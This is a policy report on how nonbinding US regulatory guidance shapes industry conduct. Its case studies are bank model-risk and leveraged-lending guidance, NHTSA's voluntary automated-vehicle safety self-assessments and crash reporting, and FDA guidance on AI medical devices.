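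The three agencies replaced their earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps model inventories, validation, monitoring and effective challenge, but presents them as sound practice that each bank can adapt. The agencies expect the guidance to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads as an attempt to cover fewer systems.

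The agencies also promised that a bank's failure to follow the new text "will not result in supervisory criticism". But a footnote still allows supervisors to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly. So an examiner can't criticise a bank merely for skipping validation, but can criticise it for lending billions based on an unchecked model. The examiner will probably use much the same ideas as before to decide whether that is unsafe. The promise should help banks most on small matters of procedure.

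The new guidance covers ordinary machine learning but not generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The agencies excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore applies to a bank's fraud-detection model but not to its customer-service chatbot, although the agencies still expect the bank to choose suitable controls for the chatbot. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, the OCC promises to ask the public for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". The request was still only a plan in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

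Examiners did not wait for it and by June were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, published in September by the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. In November the OCC (2026) gave its own examiners a framework for "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order that it uses to mean artificial intelligence.

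The OCC framework has sixteen components, including human oversight, testing, cybersecurity and outside vendors. It suggests judging an AI system by what could go wrong and how much freedom it has to act, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This principle is sensible and would also apply outside banking.

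Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) advises clients that the document sets no supervisory expectations for banks. That is formally correct because the document is addressed to examiners, but a bank that knows which sixteen subjects its examiner may raise will probably prepare an answer on each of them. Publishing an examiner's questions is an easy way to change what the examined firm does, though the result can be either good controls or only well-prepared answers.

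Supervisors have meanwhile been making it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that in August 2026 the two agencies finished standards directing examiners towards material financial risks. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the agencies also wanted less attention to process and documentation. That would reduce box-checking, but it could also reduce real safety work, because until an AI system has caused a loss, an examiner may have little to go on except the bank's testing and documentation. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap the new limits because of the growing risks from AI.

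### The leveraged-lending guidance

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt, often to pay for a buyout. In March 2013 the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC issued guidance that discouraged banks from arranging the riskiest of these loans. The agencies warned, for example, that debt of more than six times a company's annual earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) would raise concerns in most industries. Banks were unsure how strictly to follow the guidance, and in November 2014 the agencies published answers to frequently asked questions.

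Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, used the episode to study the effects of supervisory guidance. They compared the largest, most closely supervised banks with other banks and with nonbanks that have no bank supervisor, such as investment firms that also arrange loans. They also compared lending before the guidance, after it and after the clarifications. A fall in companies' demand for loans should affect every type of lender, but the guidance should mainly affect supervised lenders.

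The guidance mainly affected the large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies clarified it in 2014. The share of risky term loans that regulated banks originated also didn't fall notably until then. The 2013 text alone seems to have had little effect, even though it already had the agencies' full authority behind it.

This timing suggests that firms respond to guidance once they know how officials will apply it, though clarity may not be the whole explanation. The agencies published the answers on the same day as an annual review that criticised banks' leveraged lending, so banks learned what supervisors meant and, at the same time, that they were serious. The study can't fully separate these two influences. It is still much better evidence than most research on soft law offers, because the effect appeared at the lenders and at the time one would expect if supervision caused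 it.

Kim and colleagues found that leveraged lending moved to nonbanks, though they did not find that nonbanks lent on looser terms than banks did. They also found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their growing business in these loans. Some of the risk that had left the banks may therefore have come back indirectly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that banks cut their risky lending from $100 billion to $60 billion, and nonbanks replace $30 billion of it, funded partly by $15 billion borrowed from banks. A supervisor who looks only at banks' own leveraged loans will see a fall of $40 billion. Banks' total exposure, including the loans to nonbanks, has fallen by $25 billion. This somewhat understates the drop in their risk, because the nonbanks' investors normally take the first losses. Risky lending in the whole economy has fallen by only $10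 billion. Whether the guidance succeeded depends on which of these amounts the supervisor was trying to reduce.

When the OCC (2025) and the FDIC withdrew the guidance in December 2025, they gave this migration as a main reason. They called banks' loss of market share significant and said the guidance had pushed the lending outside the regulators' reach. They also said the guidance was too broad and covered some loans to financially strong companies. The Federal Reserve had not joined them then, according to White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

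The migration of lending to nonbanks is not a decisive argument for lighter supervision, because if nonbanks borrow from banks, supervisors can limit the risk by watching those loans more closely. *Fed's Barr* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has argued that strong bank regulation also restrains risk at nonbanks, and has warned that weaker capital requirements and supervision could give credit a temporary "sugar high". Supervisors could also try to extend the guidance to nonbanks, but they generally need a new law to do so.

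The case also complicates the worry that guidance protects incumbents, because the established banks lost business to competitors that had no examiners. Being better able to bear the costs of guidance does not help an incumbent against rivals that can avoid those costs.

AI companies could divide in a similar way. If bank examiners discourage an AI system for approving loans, a lender outside their authority may use the same system anyway, perhaps with money borrowed from a bank. But banks buy many models from outside companies, and the 2026 guidance calls for banks to validate these models even when the seller keeps the code secret. A bank can pass that demand on to its supplier in a contract. So guidance may also affect unsupervised developers through their customers, at least when the customers are big enough to insist.

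### When guidance becomes an unlawful rule

In October 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the leveraged-lending guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which the bank supervisors had not done with the guidance. Congress can then cancel a rule by a fast-track vote if the president signs the resolution or Congress overrides a veto.

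The GAO did not decide that the guidance was illegal lawmaking, though people often read its decision that way. The act covers many documents that are exempt from notice and comment, so guidance can be a "rule" that Congress may review without being a legislative rule that binds anyone. The agencies had invited public comments on a draft of the lending guidance in 2012, but they skipped the step that would have let Congress object.

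Courts consider whether an agency should have used notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 exempts from that process *interpretive rules*, which explain what existing law means, and *policy statements*, which describe how an agency intends to use its discretion. To decide whether a document is an interpretive rule, judges often ask whether the agency could have enforced the duty it describes without the document. If a statute or earlier regulation already created the duty, the document only explains it; otherwise, the agency has made new law.

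When judges review a policy statement, they mainly ask whether officials are still free to decide a case differently. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled against FDA limits on aflatoxin in corn, a poison produced by mould. The FDA had called the limits policy, but the court found that the agency had bound itself to them. In 2000 the same court struck down EPA guidance on monitoring air pollution, even though the guidance ended with a standard disclaimer that it created no obligations, because officials were treating it as binding in practice.

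Courts have not held that practical pressure alone makes guidance unlawful. If they did, a great deal of guidance would be unlawful, because the pressures that Parrillo describes are common. In 2014 the same appeals court upheld EPA guidance on water pollution from Appalachian coal mines. Mining companies said that they had no real choice but to follow it, but the court gave more weight to permit applicants' and state officials' legal freedom to ignore it. Courts will also usually hear a challenge only if the document is final and has legal consequences, and much guidance fails that test.

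A court may treat a voluntary programme as a rule if the agency backs it with a threat. In 1998 OSHA, the workplace safety agency, told employers with high injury rates that their chance of an inspection would fall by 70 to 90 per cent if they adopted a safety programme that went beyond the law. Employers who refused could expect an inspection. A business group sued, and in 1999 the Washington appeals court held that OSHA had made a rule without notice and comment, calling the voluntary form "but a veil for the threat it obscures". The EPA's 33/50 programme also seems to have brought volunteers fewer inspections, but the agency never offered that in exchange for joining. The law thus creates an odd incentive, since it is probably safer for an agency to let firms guess that cooperation will be rewarded than to tell them so.

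### Attempts to limit guidance

Banks rarely sue their examiners, so most limits on bank guidance have come from politics. In September 2018 the bank regulators jointly stated that guidance does not have the force of law and that they would not take enforcement action for violating it. Trade groups doubted that examiners would follow the statement and petitioned for a stronger commitment. In 2021 the agencies turned the statement into formal regulations, which bind the agencies. An examiner may still mention guidance as an example of safe practice but may not criticise a bank for "violating" it.

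In October 2019 President Trump signed a broader order on guidance across the government. It told agencies to put all their guidance on searchable websites and treat anything missing as withdrawn. Important new guidance normally needed 30 days of public comment. The order did not cover independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve. President Biden revoked it on his first day in office in January 2021, saying agencies needed flexibility to deal with the pandemic and other problems. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, though cancelling a revocation does not by itself revive the original order. Later that month he signed another order that sets a target of repealing ten regulations for each new one and counts guidance as regulation for that purpose.

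Formal limits on guidance may not have changed how examiners use it. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) reports that in November 2025, members of the House Financial Services Committee complained that examiners were still enforcing the leveraged-lending guidance despite the GAO's finding and the 2021 regulations. This is weak evidence, because those members wanted the guidance withdrawn and examinations are confidential. But it fits Parrillo's finding that officials and compliance staff often care little about the legal difference between guidance and rules.

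The 2021 regulations are still in force, and they are the basis for the promise in the April 2026 model guidance that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it. The OCC and FDIC have also committed to notice and comment for any new leveraged lending guidance.

### Who loses a say

Critics who accuse agencies of making law without the proper procedure think the procedure improves the result. An agency that has to answer comments must explain its reasoning and hear from people who know things it doesn't, and a court can then review its decision. These critics think that telling firms a document isn't binding makes the problem worse, because it protects the document from challenge without making it easier for firms to ignore.

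Defenders reply that without guidance, agencies would often publish nothing rather than write a rule. The law professor Peter Strauss has argued that officials will exercise discretion whether or not an agency publishes anything, and that the public is better off knowing how. Without SR 11-7, examiners would still have had opinions about models, but those opinions would have varied, and banks would have discovered them one examination at a time. Guidance is also quicker to issue. If agencies had started a rule on machine learning in 2021, it might well have been out of date by the time they finished it.

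Both arguments are mostly about regulated firms. In a 2007 article, the law professor Nina Mendelson pointed out that guidance also disadvantages the people regulation is meant to protect, such as borrowers, workers and people who live near a factory. A bank can object to a policy when it meets its supervisor, but notice and comment may be its customers' only formal chance to speak. A firm can also challenge guidance in court when an agency enforces the underlying law against it. But if guidance leads an agency to do less, the people harmed usually have no case in which to object, and courts generally won't order an agency to enforce the law.

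Mendelson's argument seems strongest for guidance that weakens protection. In August 2026, for example, seven federal agencies rescinded a 2022 document that had encouraged lenders to set up special credit programmes for underserved communities, as Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*. The law on notice and comment generally does not require agencies to consult would-be borrowers before issuing or withdrawing guidance of this kind.

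The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal agency that studies government procedure, and it commissioned Parrillo's research. In 2017 it advised agencies to state prominently that guidance does not bind the public, to train their officials accordingly, and to give people a fair chance to argue for a different lawful approach. It also advised them to decide case by case whether to ask for public comments on guidance, weighing the benefit against the delay. In 2019 it added advice on making guidance easy to find online.

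Bank regulators have since done some of this voluntarily. In September 2026, four agencies invited comments on proposed guidance about the outside companies that banks rely on (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). In November, they extended the comment period. Such consultation answers the complaint that agencies act without listening. It does less for Mendelson's borrowers, who have the right to comment but, unlike the banks, seldom have anyone whose job is to do so.

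## Voluntary safety reports for automated vehicles in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, has no equivalent of the examiners whose regular visits make guidance matter to banks, and it doesn't approve cars before sale. It writes safety standards, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency acts if a vehicle has a dangerous defect. When companies began testing automated vehicles on public roads, no standard covered the software that did the driving. NHTSA asked the companies to explain how they were keeping it safe. The request is a useful example of guidance that companies were under very little pressure to follow.

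### From a proposed letter to a voluntary report

NHTSA issued its first policy on automated vehicles in September 2016. It proposed that developers send the agency a safety assessment, which METRO Magazine's *U.S. DOT issues policy for testing, deployment of automated vehicles* (2016) describes as having 15 points. NHTSA expected the assessment to be voluntary at first but said it might require one later.

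A year later the agency replaced this plan with the *voluntary safety self-assessment*, a report that a company publishes about its own vehicles. The new guidance listed 12 safety elements, including cybersecurity, testing methods and the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive. Companies could choose the format and level of detail. The guidance stated that companies did not have to publish a report and that NHTSA would have no process for approving reports.

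### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. The employee who was supposed to be watching the road was distracted, and her account was streaming a television show. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least hit her less hard.

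Uber's testing unit had no safety plan and no safety department. A few months earlier it had cut the crew of each vehicle from two people to one. It had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. This broke no federal standard, because none required the feature.

Uber published a self-assessment in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash. By the time it resumed testing on public roads that December, it had put a second person back in each vehicle, installed cameras that raised an alarm if the operator looked away, and set up an independent safety department. The NTSB attributes the organisational changes largely to an outside review that Uber commissioned after the crash, so little of that change can be credited to the guidance.

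Writing an earlier safety report might have made Uber notice that it had no safety plan. But Uber could also have written a reassuring report that described its rule against using phones and its policy on drug tests. NTSB investigators examined records and interviewed staff, which is how they learned that Uber seldom checked its videos of operators and tested for drugs only sporadically.

In its 2019 report, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from every company testing on public roads and evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate. The board also criticised NHTSA's guidance for giving companies little idea of how to meet its goals. NHTSA had only encouraged companies to "consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor drivers' attention, which had failed in Tempe. Jennifer Homendy, then a board member, accused NHTSA of failing to regulate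 properly, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

### How many companies reported

Ford, General Motors, Nuro, Nvidia, Uber and Waymo were the first six companies to publish self-assessments. Six more, including Apple and Mercedes-Benz, had followed by the time NHTSA publicly thanked all twelve. The NTSB counted 16 reports in late 2019, when 62 developers had permits to test in California alone. In 2020, one of its investigators counted 23 reports, compared with 66 permit holders in California. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* quotes him as saying that some reports were detailed and technical, "while some are marketing brochures".

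The most recent full count comes from NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a filing that justifies the self-assessments to the White House budget office. In October 2024, NHTSA identified 59 automated-driving companies operating in the United States, of which 27 had published a self-assessment or a safety web page. The share of companies reporting rose from about a quarter to a little under half in five years, though the comparison is rough because the earlier counts used California's permit list and the later one used a national list that left out companies no longer operating. The filing's year-by-year table is also unreliable, since it dates only two reports to 2018 and 2019, which contradicts the NTSB's count of 16.

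NHTSA knew of no company that had fully updated its report, although two had added an appendix. These companies change their software often, so a report from 2018 is of limited use to someone sharing the road with the vehicle today. NHTSA's online index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, lists 26 reports and nine others whose links no longer work, including Uber's.

Cost doesn't explain why so many companies stayed out. NHTSA estimates that a self-assessment takes 600 hours of work, or about $70,600, a small sum for a company building driverless cars. For the same reason, the programme probably gave incumbents little advantage over newcomers. NHTSA expected its staff to spend under an hour reading each report and estimated the total cost to the government at $256.24 a year.

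### What a reader could check

A self-assessment is a company's own account of its precautions, like the frontier safety frameworks that AI developers now publish. One of the 12 elements is *fallback*, meaning what the vehicle does when its equipment fails or it meets conditions it can't handle. The guidance encouraged companies to have a documented process for testing the fallback, and suggested that a vehicle might bring itself to a safe stop, preferably outside an active lane of traffic.

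In a hypothetical example, Company A reports that its vehicle constantly checks itself for faults and pulls over safely when it finds one. Company B reports that its vehicle has backup brakes and a second computer, that engineers triggered 1,000 faults on a test track, and that the vehicle stopped clear of traffic 970 times. B's report is much more useful, since an engineer could at least ask about the other 30. But readers can verify only that both companies wrote something about fallback. They can't confirm the 970 stops or tell whether the faults resembled those on real roads. They also can't judge whether 97 per cent is good enough, because the guidance set no test or pass mark. Nor can they conclude that A's vehicle is less safe, as A may have run the same tests and kept the results private.

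The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, asked NHTSA to have companies explain where they would publish data on their crashes and on how much their vehicles drive. Outsiders could then use the data to "validate or contradict safety claims". NHTSA replied that this would require revising the 2017 guidance, which it was not doing.

### Why there was so little pressure

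NHTSA could use only enforcement, one of the four pressures that make firms follow guidance, and only after a defect had appeared. A company did not lose an approval or displease an examiner by publishing nothing. The agency also did not grade the reports, so a company that published a vague one was no worse off than a company that published a careful one.

State governments had more influence because some of them issued permits. Pennsylvania introduced a permit process in July 2018, and its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. Applying was voluntary, yet all six companies testing in the state applied, apparently because they wanted official approval. Officials sent every application back for more information before granting a permit. Two applicants submitted their federal self-assessment in place of the state's own risk plan, so a document that NHTSA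 barely read could matter a good deal to a state official who could withhold a permit. Six companies applying soon after a widely reported death are a small sample, though, and the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether such state rules make testing safer.

Arizona did not require an application from companies that kept an operator in the vehicle. It suspended Uber's testing after the crash, but when the NTSB issued its report in 2019, other companies could still legally test there as Uber had.

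### NHTSA's case for staying voluntary

In March 2020, NHTSA (2020) declined to require self-assessments, mainly because developers had not agreed on how to evaluate the safety information in them. It called voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and said it would reconsider when there was more agreement. In its later filing, it added that the technology was evolving too quickly for any single standard to exist, and that companies should be free to develop their own methods.

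A bad measure can make testing more dangerous, which is a good argument against setting a pass mark too early. California requires companies to report how often automated driving disengages, whether the human or the software ends it. Critics point out that a company can improve its figures by letting the software keep driving when it should disengage.

The argument is weaker as a reason not to make the reports compulsory. NHTSA could have required every company to answer the same questions without grading the answers, and the answers might have helped it work out what to measure. Pennsylvania's officials reviewed safety plans without an agreed test. Homendy, by then chair of the NTSB, raised the matter again when NHTSA sought to renew the programme in 2024, saying that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient". NHTSA kept the reports voluntary and repeated that it does not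 approve them.

### Mandatory crash reports

NHTSA had meanwhile made a different kind of report compulsory. Federal law lets it order companies to answer questions, and in June 2021 it used this power to issue *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a human supervises. A company has to report a crash if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash meets certain criteria, such as involving a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated airbag.

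NHTSA could collect crash reports before anyone agreed on what makes an automated vehicle safe, because it only had to define which crashes counted. NHTSA says its timely information about crashes had previously been limited and had varied by company. An older reporting system produced quarterly figures that didn't identify automated vehicles, and it included a fatal crash only if someone had alleged a defect.

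NHTSA expects about four new self-assessments a year. In a 2026 filing on the crash order, also titled *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, it estimates that it will receive reports of about 5,400 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and up to 3,700 involving driver assistance. The first data, published in June 2022, covered 392 driver-assistance crashes over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. These data showed the agency where to investigate, which no self-assessment had done. They did not show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, since Tesla had many cars using it and could detect crashes remotely.

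A crash in San Francisco shows the difference between self-assessments and crash reports. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, so a reader of a self-assessment would have had no reason to object to it. Cruise left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA and agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty, whereas it would have faced no penalty for an omission from a self-assessment.

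Crash reports have their own weaknesses. They rarely include mileage, so a company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles looks worse than one with 10 crashes in 1 million, although its crash rate is half as high. Uber's decision to rely on one unsupervised employee also would not have shown up in crash data until somebody was hurt. A competent official who read an honest safety plan might have questioned that decision earlier.

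NHTSA loosened the order in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The agency said it often hadn't followed up on reports for several days anyway. Companies also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because the car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* argues that NHTSA should have been strengthening the requirements. In 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order, which names 106 companies, in its current form.

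### The position in 2026

NHTSA now plans to write binding standards for how automated vehicles drive. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had recently recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. Morrison had also told developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews. The 2017 guidance had listed emergency vehicles and temporary work zones among the things an automated vehicle should be able to handle, and Waymo had been among the first companies to publish a self-assessment.

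The standards are at an early stage. The Unified Agenda, the federal government's list of planned rules, scheduled a preliminary request for comments for October 2026. It also states that there is still "no uniform approach" to assessing the safety of these vehicles, much the same obstacle that NHTSA cited in 2020.

The government is still issuing guidance while standards are pending. In July 2026 NHTSA published interim guidance and asked for comments. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, asked the agency to address robotaxis that first responders can't quickly move from emergency scenes (*A national AV framework must address the needs of cities*, 2026). A national strategy followed in September. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it replaces the Department of Transportation's policy statements going back to 2016 but creates no binding duties.

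Congress could make some safety documents compulsory sooner. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called for mandatory safety management systems, formal company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. Uber's testing unit had no such system in 2018. A transport bill that a House committee approved in the spring would require automated trucks to have a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026) reports that the manufacturer would lead that work. If the bill passes, its value will depend heavily on whether officials check the evidence and can keep a truck off the road when the evidence doesn't convince them.

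## Draft and final guidance on AI medical devices

A company usually needs the FDA's authorisation before it can sell software that looks for strokes on brain scans, whereas it can put a driverless car on American roads without NHTSA's approval. Medical devices therefore show how much nonbinding guidance can do when the agency that writes it can also keep a product off the market. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring such devices after sale.

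Most of them reached the market through *premarket notification*, usually called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low to moderate risk has no equivalent on sale, so its maker files a *De Novo* request instead. High-risk devices need *premarket approval*, the most demanding route, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective.

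### Why the guidance carries weight

FDA guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to a standard phrase that the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes from guidance on AI. But the law doesn't specify how many scans a company should test its software on, or how many hospitals they should come from. The FDA has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and it uses guidance to explain what it expects to see.

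An FDA reviewer can ask for information missing from a 510(k) application, which stops the review clock until the company answers. The agency has agreed with the industry that reviewers should state the basis for each request, such as a section of a final rule, a final guidance document or a recognised technical standard. Reviewers who follow the agency's procedures will therefore often take questions straight from guidance. Suppose the guidance recommends separate results for men and women, and a company reports only an overall figure. The company has broken no law, but it still has to find the missing figures or persuade the reviewer that they don't matter, and it can't sell the device in the meantime.

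In *Governance by the Backdoor*, the law professor Lars Noah traces how the FDA came to rely on guidance as formal rules became slower to make. By the mid-1990s the agency had well over a thousand guidance documents. After complaints that staff treated them as binding, it adopted "Good Guidance Practices" in 1997, which included an explicit disclaimer of legal force. Congress soon told the agency to turn these practices into regulations. Noah doubts that they changed much, since an agency that controls both enforcement and licensing can get "voluntary" compliance with almost any request.

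Noah also objects that guidance doesn't bind the FDA, so a company can follow a document closely and still be refused. This is legally correct, but the regulations allow staff to depart from guidance only with good reason and a supervisor's agreement, which gives companies some protection against surprises.

### How companies use drafts

The FDA marks its draft guidance "Not for implementation". A draft is formally an invitation to comment, and reviewers aren't supposed to cite one as the basis for a request. But they can raise the same point as a scientific question, and companies can learn from the draft which questions to expect.

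Companies have reason to follow draft guidance because devices take a long time to develop. Suppose a company began collecting scans in early 2025 to train software that it would submit in 2027, and a new draft recommended recording each patient's age, sex and race. Recording these details from the start takes little extra work. If the company waits for the final version and then needs the details, it may have to collect the scans again. So following the draft can be sensible even if the company thinks the FDA will probably never finish it.

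The FDA wants companies to use the recommendations in its 2025 draft on AI devices throughout development, according to Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers*. That is hard to reconcile with the draft label on the document's cover. WCG, a clinical research contractor, told developers they would benefit from aligning with the draft early. The law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara warned device makers to expect to spend more time on design documentation. Both firms sell help with FDA applications, so they have an interest in companies taking drafts seriously. Their advice shows what device makers were hearing, but applications are confidential, so outsiders can't count how many companies followed the draft.

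Further questions from a reviewer can be expensive. MedTech Dive (2026), citing an analyst's figures, reported that the average premarket approval took nearly 599 days in the first half of 2026, up from about 402 a year earlier. The analyst attributed the rise to a few unusually slow cases among only 23 approvals. Most AI devices take the quicker 510(k) route, but a small company with one product and limited cash can't count on an average wait.

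### Planned changes to AI devices

A company that significantly changes an authorised device ordinarily needs a new authorisation. That is awkward for AI software, which developers could improve every few months as they collect more data. In 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on approving such changes in advance, and in December 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to do so. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024, which it reissued in August 2025.

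The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a three-part plan that a company submits with its device. The plan covers the changes the company intends to make to the device, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks.

Suppose a company has trained its stroke software on scans from two makes of scanner and wants to add a third. It writes a plan that describes the change as retraining on scans from the third make. The plan also sets a test: the new version must find at least 92 per cent of the strokes in scans it has never seen, and do no worse than the old version on the first two makes. Finally, the company considers what could go wrong, such as that more false alarms might lead radiologists to ignore the software. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release the new version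 without another application, but only if it passes the test. Using the software on children instead of adults would generally need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for sorting changes in this way.

Companies have an unusually good reason to follow this guidance, because it helps them avoid future applications. The guidance is nonbinding, but a company must keep to its plan once the plan is authorised, and making a significant change outside it without a new authorisation is against the law. The company in the example set the 92 per cent figure in response to a recommendation, but the FDA can enforce it once the plan is authorised.

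Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, and the law firm King & Spalding both say the final version stayed close to the draft. The most noticeable change was that the final version covered AI in general, not only machine learning. A company that had followed the draft for those 20 months would have had little to redo.

Final guidance can differ from the drafts that preceded it. The FDA published draft guidance in 2017 on software that helps doctors make decisions, replaced it with a new draft in 2019 and finished it only in 2022. The final version created a problem for developers who had planned products around the drafts, because it regulated some software they had expected to be exempt, including programs that give a patient a risk score for a particular disease.

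### The draft on managing devices through their life

The FDA's much broader draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), sets out what an application for an AI device should contain and how the company should manage the device from design to retirement. It recommends that a company explain where its data came from, how it kept test data separate from training data, how the software performs for different groups of patients and how users will understand its output. It also recommends a plan for detecting whether the software gets worse after sale. The appendices include an example of a *model card*, a short standard description of an AI model and its limits, and a sample public summary that contains one.

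The FDA has moved slowly on this document. In October 2023 RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory staff, reported that the draft was among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2024. The agency missed that date by three months, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). For fiscal 2026 it put the final version on its "B-list", to be finished if resources allowed, according to MedTech Dive. The document was still a draft in July 2026, a year and a half after publication. In October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

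The FDA may not lose much by leaving the guidance in draft. If companies already follow it, they supply most of the evidence the agency wants, and FDA staff can work on something else. The companies bear more of the cost because they have to spend money following a draft that could still change.

The FDA also has less leverage when its recommendations cover the period after sale, because a device maker, like the pesticide makers in Parrillo's study, depends less on the agency once it has its authorisation. Gradual loss of accuracy in an AI device is easy to miss, and *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture it because nobody has to report it as an event. An authorised plan for changes or a condition of approval can require a company to keep checking, but a draft recommendation can't unless the company has turned it into a commitment.

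Guidance on generative AI is further behind. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency's final guidance on planned changes came more than five years after its 2019 discussion paper. At that pace, it would finish guidance on generative AI in about 2032.

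### What the public summaries reveal

If nonbinding documents improve practice, the improvement should show in what companies disclose about their devices. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine-learning practice, covering subjects such as representative data and monitoring after release. Researchers later reviewed 1,012 public summaries of AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to December 2024. They scored each summary from 0 to 17 for how many categories of information it reported about the model's development and performance.

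The average score was 3.3 out of 17. After the principles came out, scores rose by 0.88 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). The rise is unlikely to be chance, but it was less than one extra category, and the average summary afterwards still covered only about four. Nearly half of the devices had no reported clinical study, and more than half had no reported measure of performance.

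The principles may not have caused the small rise. They applied to the whole industry at once, so there is no comparison group. The mix of devices and public interest in AI also changed over the same years, and either change could have led companies to disclose more. If the principles did have a large effect on companies' conduct, it did not show up in what the public could read. This fits the idea that FDA guidance is powerful because companies need the agency's permission. A company has to satisfy the reviewer, and it can do that with a thorough application even if the public summary contains little detail.

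For the same reason, the low scores don't prove that companies tested their devices badly. In the 510(k) process, the company writes the public summary and has little reason to tell competitors how it designed its tests. Suppose a company tests its software on 2,000 scans from eight hospitals and gives the FDA separate results for each hospital, age group and sex. If the public summary states only that testing showed the device to be as safe and effective as an earlier one, the summary will score close to zero. Diab and Lotter argue in *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* that critics often confuse weak testing with weak disclosure. *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, AuntMinnie's article on their work, reports that the FDA's requirements are also deliberately flexible, so readers can't fill the gaps by assuming that every company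 ran the same tests.

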